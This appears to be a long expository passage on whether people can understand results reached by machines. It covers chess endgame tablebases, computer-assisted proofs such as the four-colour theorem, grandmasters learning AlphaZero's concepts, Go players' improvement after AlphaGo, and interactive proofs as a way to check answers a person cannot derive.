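Proof length depends on both the reasoner and the axioms. Any reasoner who sticks to a weak system must produce long proofs, though a machine can check a trillion-symbol proof that a person could not. Stronger axioms would shorten the proofs for both. Limits on working memory and reading speed come from the human brain, and these theorems don't imply that machines must share them.

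## Chess endings and colouring problems settled by exhaustive search

People care about some facts that only an enormous calculation has established. Chess players argued for centuries about which small groups of pieces can beat which others, and since the 1970s computers have settled many of these arguments by working through every possible position. These results come without explanations, and players have spent decades looking for some. Chess endings are therefore a good test of how well people can understand a result that a machine reached by brute force.

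### Working back from checkmate

A tablebase lists the value of every chess position with a given small number of pieces. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed that computers could build such tables by working backwards from checkmate.

Suppose that White has a king and a queen and Black has only a king. Players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. A program builds the table like this:

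1. It lists every position in which Black is in checkmate. One has the white king on c6, the queen on b7 and the black king on b8. Another has the white king on c6, the queen on d7 and the black king on d8.
2. It marks every position from which White can reach a checkmate in one move. If the white king is on c6, the queen on h7 and the black king on b8, the queen can go to b7. If the black king is on d8 instead, the queen can go to d7.
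3. It marks every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position it has already marked. If the white king is on c6, the queen on h7 and the black king on c8, Black can move only to b8 or d8, and both lose.
4. It marks every position from which White can reach one of those. If the white king is on c5 instead, with the queen on h7 and the black king on c8, White moves the king to c6 and mates on the next move.

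The program keeps working backwards until it finds no new positions to mark, and any position still unmarked is a draw. It needs the rules of chess but no knowledge of strategy. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces, so people have to build the smaller tables first.

After allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are about 37,000 ways to place a king and queen against a king, and each further piece multiplies the number by about 60. There are about 26 billion positions with five pieces and 424 trillion with seven. In 2018 Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo finished a compact set of tables for seven pieces, which takes up 18.4 terabytes. Eight pieces, a quarter of the 32 that start a game, allow about 38 quadrillion positions, and work on them continues in 2026. The chess website Lichess has hosted a partial table since 2025. It contains about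 1.3 percent of the eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach.

### A grandmaster against the table

Players have known since the 18th century that a queen should beat a rook, and in 1895 Edward Freeborough published a 130-page book on this ending alone. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle, a chess computer from Bell Labs that defended with a tablebase. From the starting position, perfect play would have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves. Browne had 50, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw.

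Rubery writes in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* that the ending looks easy because most defenders don't know how to make it hard. Browne studied it and played again later that month from a different position, this time capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. DavidMMIX's notes in *Browne v Belle* point out that the last 16 moves repeatedly use zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if they could pass but every legal move makes their position worse.

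The tables revealed a defence whose difficulty earlier writers had overlooked. Black keeps the rook on the third row from the edge, between the two kings. White's queen may be close to the black king, but the winning move takes it away to the middle of the board. There it covers every safe square the rook could use on that row, so Black has to move the king. The queen can then move to the other side with check.

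John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, divides the win into four stages. He thinks that a strong player can work out how to break the last line of defence during a game, but has to learn the queen's retreat in advance. It is enough to know how to win from two positions. Players can explain the retreat and use it in positions they have never seen, so they understand something that began as a table. The win still takes skill to carry out. Peter Svidler, one of the world's best players, failed to win this ending against Boris Gelfand in 2001, and Alexander Morozevich failed against Dmitry Jakovenko in 2006.

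### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz claimed that a knight could hold out against two bishops if it stood next to a corner with its king beside it. Chess books repeated this for more than a century. John Roycroft, editor of the endings magazine *EG*, suggested that Ken Thompson of Bell Labs compute the answer, which they published in 1983. The bishops win from almost every position, though they may need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight.

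Roycroft then tried to describe one of the longest wins in words. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, reproduce his account, which has five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | up to 12 |
| 2 | White slowly drives Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence | about 14 |
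| 3 | White reaches one of only four positions that break this defence for good | about 8 |
| 4 | Black tries again and again to rebuild the defence, and fails | more than 20 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | about 12 |

Four of these phases have a goal that a player could remember. Roycroft could say much less about the fourth phase, which he found in no textbook and described as having moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery". The tables had refuted part of human theory, and people had replaced most of it.

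The 66 moves also exceeded the 50 a player is allowed. In 1988 the world chess federation raised the limit to 75 for this ending and a few others, but returned it to 50 in 1992.

### 549 moves

In 1991, Lewis Stiller used a parallel computer to find a position in which White, with a rook and knight against two knights, can force a win but needs 243 moves to win a piece and 262 to give checkmate. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through such wins, compared the experience to learning the meaning of life in Estonian, and thought that a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner.

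In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight in which the winning side needs 517 moves to reach a simpler win. In 2012, while completing the seven-piece tables, researchers at Moscow State University found a position in which White needs 549 moves to force checkmate, which is still the longest win with seven pieces. The longest eight-piece win that Bourzutschky had found by 2021 takes 584 moves to reach a simpler ending. Many people had expected a win of about 1,000 moves with eight pieces, but the search was far from complete.

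Anyone with access to the tables can check each of the 549 moves. The table lists 549 moves remaining before White's first move and 548 after Black's reply, and the number keeps falling. Someone who asks why White made a particular move learns only that no other move wins faster. Nobody has divided this win into phases or named a plan in it.

### The human window

Donald Michie, who helped found AI research in Britain, asked what form the knowledge in a tablebase would need to take before people could use it. At one extreme, a program can play an ending by storing the whole table and looking up every move, which takes a huge memory and almost no calculation. At the other, it can store only the rules and search ahead, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. If each player has ten choices at every turn, looking ahead 20 moves by each side means examining 10⁴⁰ lines of play.

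People can neither memorise a complete endgame table nor calculate every line to its end. A master knows perhaps 50,000 patterns, while the table for two bishops against a knight covers about 250 million positions, and even a master can calculate only a little way ahead. Michie called the range between these extremes, where a method needs no more memory or calculation than a person has, the "human window". *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, analyses this trade-off in chess endings and suggests that the window offers a clue to how a machine would have to represent what it knows to match human thinking.

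Looking beyond chess, Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that it would be dangerous to automate air-traffic control or nuclear warning systems unless people as well as computers could interpret the rules the systems ran on.

Michie's group used chess endings to measure how much a person could learn from exhaustive tables. Roycroft had learned rook against knight so well from its tables that he made no mistakes when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him in 1980. The group then tested him on two bishops against knight, before and after giving him unlimited access to Thompson's table. He achieved only partial mastery, even though he was probably the world's leading expert on endings.

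The group then chose an ending they thought would be even harder, queen against two bishops, in which the queen wins but may need 71 moves. In 1988 they sent one 71-move win to 13 masters and endgame specialists and asked them to describe its main features in their own words. Only three replied, and they asked to remain anonymous.

One analysis found no phases, only some recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away from the other pieces. Another described White freeing the king for ten moves, squeezing Black from both sides for 33 and then driving Black towards a corner for 28, and compared the queen to a sheepdog and the king to a shepherd. A third divided the same game at moves 5, 24 and 60.

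The third writer gave the most careful and most doubtful answer. They recognised every manoeuvre they noticed, but wondered whether the computer had used others that they missed because they were new. They saw no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres and suspected there was none. They wrote that players invent phases, and questioned whether these really exist.

The two sets of phases share no boundary, which supports the doubt. But three replies out of 13 is weak evidence, and the letter included Roycroft's five phases as a model, which may have encouraged people to look for phases. The masters also had to explain the fastest possible win. A slower win might follow a much simpler plan, and the third writer pointed out that players need an organised procedure rather than the shortest route.

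### Books and programs that look for rules

Nunn took this approach in three books between 1992 and 1995, which analyse more than 20 endings using Thompson's tables. He sometimes preferred a win that was a few moves longer than necessary if a player could remember it. He ended the third book confident that people would continue to find human-friendly explanations.

Michie's group wanted programs to find the explanations. Stephen Muggleton wrote a program called CIGOL that could invent a concept from raw examples. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a test with two kings and a white rook, in which CIGOL had to learn which positions were illegal. The user entered one position with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, and another with the kings on c5 and d6. Both are illegal because the kings are next to each other.

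CIGOL first suggested that the kings' columns were enough to make a position illegal, whatever their rows, and the user rejected this. It then proposed a new relation that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". A person therefore had to confirm that each new concept meant something. This was an advance in machine learning, although adjacency is a concept that even children understand.

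In 2009 Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko studied a harder ending, in which checkmate with a bishop and knight can take up to 33 moves. Their program learned rules from the tablebase and picked out positions where those rules worked badly. A chess expert explained what mattered in those positions, and the program used the explanations to learn better rules. This produced an ordered list of goals that a student could follow. But players already knew how to win this ending, and the expert had supplied many of the concepts.

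The following table compares the endings by the number of moves that the winning side may need to win a piece or give checkmate.

| Ending | Longest win | What people got from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 31 | a method that strong players can learn |
| Two bishops against knight | 66 | a plan with one long, obscure phase |
| Queen against two bishops | 71 | the knowledge that the queen wins, and some conflicting outlines |
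| Rook and knight against two knights | 243 | a list of moves |
| Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 | a list of moves |

### Four colours

Some mathematical theorems also rest on long lists of cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

Their proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country with a neighbour to get a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. We could then restore the country and give it a colour that none of its neighbours use. Mathematicians call such an arrangement reducible, meaning that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it.

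Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Countries with three or four neighbours are reducible, but nobody could show the same for a country with five. Appel and Haken therefore drew up a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in every map, and used a computer to show that all of them are reducible. Some of the arrangements are surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, which can have 199,291 essentially different colourings, and the program had to deal with all of them.

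Haken said in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof of the four-colour theorem, on perhaps 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it. Gamburd (2026) recounts the remark in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* and argues that people still understand why the theorem is true, because humans devised the strategy and the computer's part was tedious rather than deep.

People understand only part of why the four colour theorem is true. They understand why it follows if every arrangement of countries on a certain list is reducible. They also have a rough idea of why most of the arrangements should be, since those with many countries inside a small ring usually are. But nobody can explain why all of them are, except by saying that a computer checked them. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas shortened the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed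 a formal proof. The theorem became more certain and the argument shorter, but the proof still depended on a long list.

### The break at 7,825

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could work out whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

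If we colour 3 and 4 red, then 5 has to be blue. Since 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple, 12 and 13 cannot both be blue. Each choice limits others, and conflicts become harder to avoid as the numbers grow.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that we can colour each whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that we can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825. They published a colouring that proves the first half, and a computer can check every triple in it almost instantly. For the second half, they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. They split the problem into about a million cases and ran programs on 800 processors for about two days. The programs did not try the colourings one at a time, because one conflict could rule out a vast number of them. The resulting proof took up about 200 terabytes,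 and a separate program checked it.

The number 7,825 is the largest member of seven Pythagorean triples. One contains 625 and 7,800, and another contains 5,180 and 5,865. If the first pair is red and the second pair is blue, there is no colour left for 7,825. The proof shows that every successful colouring up to 7,824 leads to a conflict of this kind. It does not explain why the conflict becomes unavoidable at 7,825 and not at 7,000 or 9,000.

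### Is it a proof if nobody can read it?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. The new proof was not surveyable, because no mathematician had gone through the computer's part of it. They accepted it because they had learned from experience that computers were reliable. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly by experiment.

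Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars and a genius among them called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs the others can follow. Later he only announces some of his results, and the others accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but thought both were appeals to authority.

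Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking whether something is a proof, so a new way of checking does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that hand calculations also depend on experience. Anyone who relies on a long sum assumes that whoever did it was careful and that nobody misread a digit. In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that people can accept a computer's result much as they accept another person's word, without the theorem becoming an experimental finding.

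These replies largely succeed in showing that people know the theorem, and Gonthier's formal proof strengthens them. But they only address verification. Many mathematicians complained instead that the proof taught them very little, just as the Martians could rely completely on Simon's word and still learn nothing they could use on their next problem.

Surveyability also covers cases that differ greatly in length. Someone reading 20 pages a day could finish Haken's 30,000 pages in about four years. Reading the 200-terabyte proof at one character per second, eight hours a day, would take about 19 million years.

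### Explanations not yet found?

Nobody has found a short explanation for the longest chess wins or the number 7,825, or shown that one is impossible. A short program can print the whole seven-piece tablebase, given enough time, so the table is compressible, unlike the digits of Omega. Nobody knows whether its contents can be derived in a way that a person could follow.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the best-known theorem about the difficulty of chess in 1981. It shows that any method that can find the winner of every position needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, if the number of pieces grows too. The theorem does not apply to endings with seven pieces, because the number of positions then grows much more slowly.

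So far, broad facts seem easier to explain than exact numbers. Players can say a lot about why two bishops beat a knight, but little about why the win takes up to 66 moves. The same may be true of Pythagorean triples. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira proved, without an exhaustive search, that two numbers from some triple must share a colour however many colours we use. Someone may also find an argument of this kind that two colours always fail in the end. An illuminating reason why they fail at exactly 7,825 would be more surprising, because that number depends on how thousands of triples overlap.

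The number 549 is unlikely to have a short explanation, since it is the most extreme value among hundreds of trillions. A plan that wins that ending more slowly would be a better target, but nobody knows whether such a plan would fit within the human window.

There is some evidence that much of the information in a tablebase can be stored in far less space. Modern chess programs that have learned to evaluate positions play only slightly better with the tables, and what they have learned takes up many thousands of times less storage. This small gain does not show that they could handle the 549-move win, because endings like that almost never occur in real games. The programs also examine millions of positions before choosing a move, so a person could not simply copy their method, but might be able to learn some of the patterns that guide the search.

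## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned such patterns without studying any human games. Google DeepMind gave it only the rules and had it play against itself until it was far stronger than any person. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The network cannot store every position as a tablebase does, so it has to rely on patterns that carry over from one position to another.

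McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts emerged inside the network during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

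### A concept as a list of weights

When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Layer 19, near the end, produces 16,384. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

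To find the weights, they compared plans. AlphaZero's search settles on a best line of play and also explores weaker ones. If AlphaZero prefers the best line because of some concept, the concept's score should be higher along that line than along the others. (If the plan is meant to prevent something, the score should be lower.) Suppose that a layer had only three numbers:

| Position | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
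|---|---|---|---|
| Best line, after one move | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Weaker line, after one move | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Best line, after two moves | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Weaker line, after two moves | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Only the first number is higher on the best line both times, so putting all the weight on it works. Each of the other two is higher on one line after one move and higher on the other line after two. In general, if z⁺ is the numbers on the best line, z⁻ those on a weaker line and v the weights, the method looks for the v with the smallest total size such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Keeping the total small makes most of the weights zero, which removes irrelevant information.

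To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions from AlphaZero's games in which a slightly earlier version of the program preferred a different move. The earlier version was 75 rating points weaker, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 60 percent of the points.

### Teaching a weaker network first

This method produces many directions, some of which may represent familiar ideas or apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They collected other positions, which they call prototypes, as examples of the concept. In each prototype, the concept's score was higher along AlphaZero's chosen line than along a weaker one.

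The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero, from partway through its training, as the student. They chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's examples, so that it could play chess but had not learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the cases they present, the student improved much more when trained on the concept's examples. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

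The researchers then checked whether each concept was new. They fed games by grandmasters and games by AlphaZero through the network, extracted a set of basic directions from each, and tried to rebuild the concept from each set. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always rebuilt it more accurately. This is a reasonable measure of whether an idea appears in human play, but it cannot show that no human knows the idea, since players may understand plans they rarely get to use.

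### The grandmasters' scores

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess. Kramnik and Gukesh have held the world title, Hou the women's world title, and Vachier-Lagrave the world title in blitz, a fast form of chess. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well, having co-written McGrath and colleagues' study.

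The test had three phases. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, including the moves it expected to follow. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. The published scores are anonymous:

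| Player | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Every player improved, and their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. But there was no control group of players, although Schut and colleagues had compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves in general, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they argue that top players look for such moves anyway. But Player 1, who found none of the first 12 solutions, evidently could have looked harder for them.

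The samples are also very small. With four puzzles per concept, one lucky answer changes the score by 25 percentage points. Each player studied different concepts, so each concept was tested on only one player. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and produce a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not pure luck, but it is much less certain than the reported figure implies. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

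### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one puzzle, White has to choose its ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black chases it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop goes back to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

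The pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. Most players would save the queen, but AlphaZero captures the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7.

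In return, White's remaining bishop has an open diagonal towards Black's king, and Black has lost the bishop that guarded h6. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7, where the king would protect it.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. One purpose is to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king, which gains space and opens lines on that side of the board. This plan goes against what players learn, which is to keep their king sheltered and not to give away pieces or pawns. The grandmaster missed it, and after seeing the solution called the queen move useful but the sacrifice "not natural". This player solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, then two of four new ones after studying it.

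Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also found that it was linked inside the network to two familiar ideas, gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster could apply the concept to new positions, which is part of understanding it, but neither the grandmaster nor the researchers could fully explain it.

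The Lichess post questions how much the players learned. Grandmasters know that provoking a pawn to advance can create a weakness. They may have missed the bishop move because they did not see, several moves ahead, that the queen sacrifice would work with the pawn on h6. In that case they lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate rather than one of its concepts. This account of the bishop puzzle is plausible, but it does not by itself explain why the players did better on new puzzles. Seeing the solutions may have taught them to consider sacrifices they would usually dismiss.

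### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

The four players saw only a small selection of what the method had found. The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

Schut and colleagues attribute the loss of 97.6 percent of the concepts to their rule for choosing a student, which required a version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept. Some concepts may have dropped out because every available version already knew them, and the article does not separate these from concepts that a student tried and failed to learn. The figure therefore does not show that 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

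An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, because the selection would have removed any others before the grandmasters saw them.

People may still be unable to learn a concept that passes the filter. The student was a version of AlphaZero, which could use thousands of numbers at once, while a grandmaster can hold about four items in working memory and relies on chunks built through practice. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and it looks for one concept behind each plan. A plan that depends on five concepts together might be much harder to teach.

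Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks become less like people in the layers closest to their decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network other than AlphaZero that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. However, a concept that is hard to detect inside a network may still be easy to teach.

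### Go before and after 2016

Professional Go players have learned from superhuman programs on a far larger scale. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. People were much better than computers until March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Strong programs became publicly available the following year.

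*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program KataGo was used to estimate how much worse the player's choice was than KataGo's. If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the player's 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

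They also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier and were much better. They had scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves before then, but only about 0.1 lower afterwards.

Players could have made these gains by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. Scores also rose when the researchers counted only moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 percent of the total. Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended play. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point almost every game is unlike any earlier one. Together, these results make it very unlikely that players improved by memorisation alone. The first test is the weakest, because a player could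 have memorised a good move that another program preferred to KataGo's.

Better training or more online play might also have raised the scores. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study that comes closer to having a control group. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those serving in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not. The paper also reports that young professionals gained considerably more than older ones.

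Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades but, unlike in Go, no significant effect from the neural-network programs of the late 2010s. One likely reason is that chess players had been training with extremely strong programs since around 2000. In Go, the programs went from weaker than professionals to much stronger within a few years, so players had more to learn at once.

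### Principles or moves?

Go players have copied some moves from programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as an AlphaGo-like program. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), which used 118,348 games played since 1600, found only a modest, short-lived change in the mix of opening moves. Beheim takes this as a sign that people and programs had already been converging. The study concentrated on the first few moves, which are the easiest to memorise but offer the least to learn about strategy.

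*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the board players leave unsettled. It treats each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network, and links two points more strongly if an extra stone somewhere tends to change the prospects of both. The measure, called tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If four areas form two separate pairs, each with a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four are linked to one another at that strength, it is 3. When tension is high, players cannot easily deal with one part of the board at a time, so the measure loosely resembles Halford's relational complexity.

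Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and settled above its old level. Ordinary improvement would not explain this, because tension among amateurs falls as players get better and stop creating so many messy local fights. AlphaGo cannot explain the whole change either, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, around the time Go programs started to improve. The results suggest that professionals learned a general way of playing, since tension is highest in the middle of the game, where memorised sequences are of little use.

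Professionals still play with slightly less tension than the strongest programs. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that limited working memory leads them to settle weak groups early to keep the game manageable. They did not test this, but it would fit their finding that people make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates stay low. However, players who make more mistakes in complicated positions have good reason to avoid them whatever causes the mistakes, so the finding does not show that working memory is responsible.

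### Teaching a strategy from scratch

Unlike the chess study, the laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) had a control group. Its 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points. People tend to avoid early losses, but a simple learning program found the strategy after a few minutes of training.

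The researchers arranged people into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Later players chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing each candidate's score but not whether the candidate was human. They then played networks they had never seen.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups found the strategy unaided. In 9 of the 15 groups that had started with machines, people learned it and passed it on through every later generation. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each generation of the mixed groups described it in words, which shows that many of them understood what they were doing.

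This shows that people can learn, explain and teach a strategy that they would almost never have found. But the strategy fits in a sentence, so it is far easier than AlphaZero's concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues expect machines to have a lasting effect only when their discoveries are hard to make and not too hard to pass on. A possible exception they mention is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had not yet given biologists new intuitions like those Go players gained.

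### How to look for a ceiling

In all these cases, people learned something from a stronger system. But either the researchers had selected what to teach, or the players had picked up whatever they could. Nobody recorded what Go professionals tried and failed to learn from their programs. To find the limit of what people can learn, researchers would have to include ideas that people may not be able to learn.

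Researchers could take AlphaZero's concepts, including the difficult ones, and rank them by how many examples a student network needs to learn each one. Strong players would then study either examples of one concept or an equal number of random positions from AlphaZero's games. Everyone would solve new puzzles before the lessons, straight afterwards and some months later. Several players would need to study each concept and solve dozens of puzzles on it instead of four.

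Some questions should require no calculation, such as asking players which of two positions from the end of AlphaZero's lines is better. Players who learned to judge these positions correctly but still missed the moves leading to them would be limited by calculation. If they could not learn to judge the positions either, the problem would be the concept or the way it was taught.

Players would also need more time and better teaching than the grandmasters had. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players play on against AlphaZero to see how it responds to their ideas. The grandmasters saw only sequences of moves, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their choices in English. These explanations might be wrong or too simple, so players should still have to solve new puzzles.

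A ceiling would appear as a group of concepts on which players stopped improving, however long they studied, while student networks kept learning. If even a small network could learn such a concept, the concept would have a fairly compact form, so the players would not have failed for lack of a pattern to find. Even then, the experiment would have shown only a practical limit, because a better diagram or a new term might still make the concept learnable.

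## Model-written solutions that people can or cannot check

People who cannot learn the concept behind a machine's answer may still be able to check the answer. Computer scientists often illustrate this with a colour-blind man, Victor, and two balls that look identical to him. Peggy tells him that one is red and the other green.

To test Peggy, Victor holds a ball in each hand and puts his hands behind his back. He tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

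After 20 correct answers, Victor has very good reason to believe Peggy, but he still can't see the difference between the balls or say which one is red. He also can't easily convince others, because anyone watching a video of the test might suspect that he and Peggy had agreed on the swaps beforehand.

### Checking by asking questions

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of exchange into a general theory of interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little but can ask random questions. A good procedure is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

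Suppose that a lamp has two switches and is on when at least one of them is up. Let x be 1 if the first switch is up and 0 if it is down, and let y describe the second switch in the same way. The formula x + y − xy then equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The prover claims that three settings of the switches turn the lamp on, and the verifier checks this as follows:

1. The prover adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
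2. The verifier picks a random number for x, such as 5, although no switch has a position 5. The prover's formula gives 6. The prover then sends the lamp formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as it should be.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, such as 7. The prover's latest formula gives −23. The verifier puts both numbers into the original lamp formula and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and so accepts the claim.

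A prover who claimed that there were four settings would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. At x = 5 this gives 11 instead of 6, so the next formula has to be false too. The prover might send y + 5, which gives 5 + 6 = 11, but at y = 7 it gives 12 instead of −23, and the verifier rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula can match the true one at no more than one number. If the verifier picks from a million numbers, the chance that it accepts the false claim is at most 2 in a million, one for each formula.

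Trying all four settings would be quicker for this lamp, but a lamp with 100 switches has about 10³⁰ settings. If a short formula describes its wiring, the verifier needs only about 100 rounds of questions. At the end the verifier is almost certain how many settings turn the lamp on, but doesn't know why that many do.

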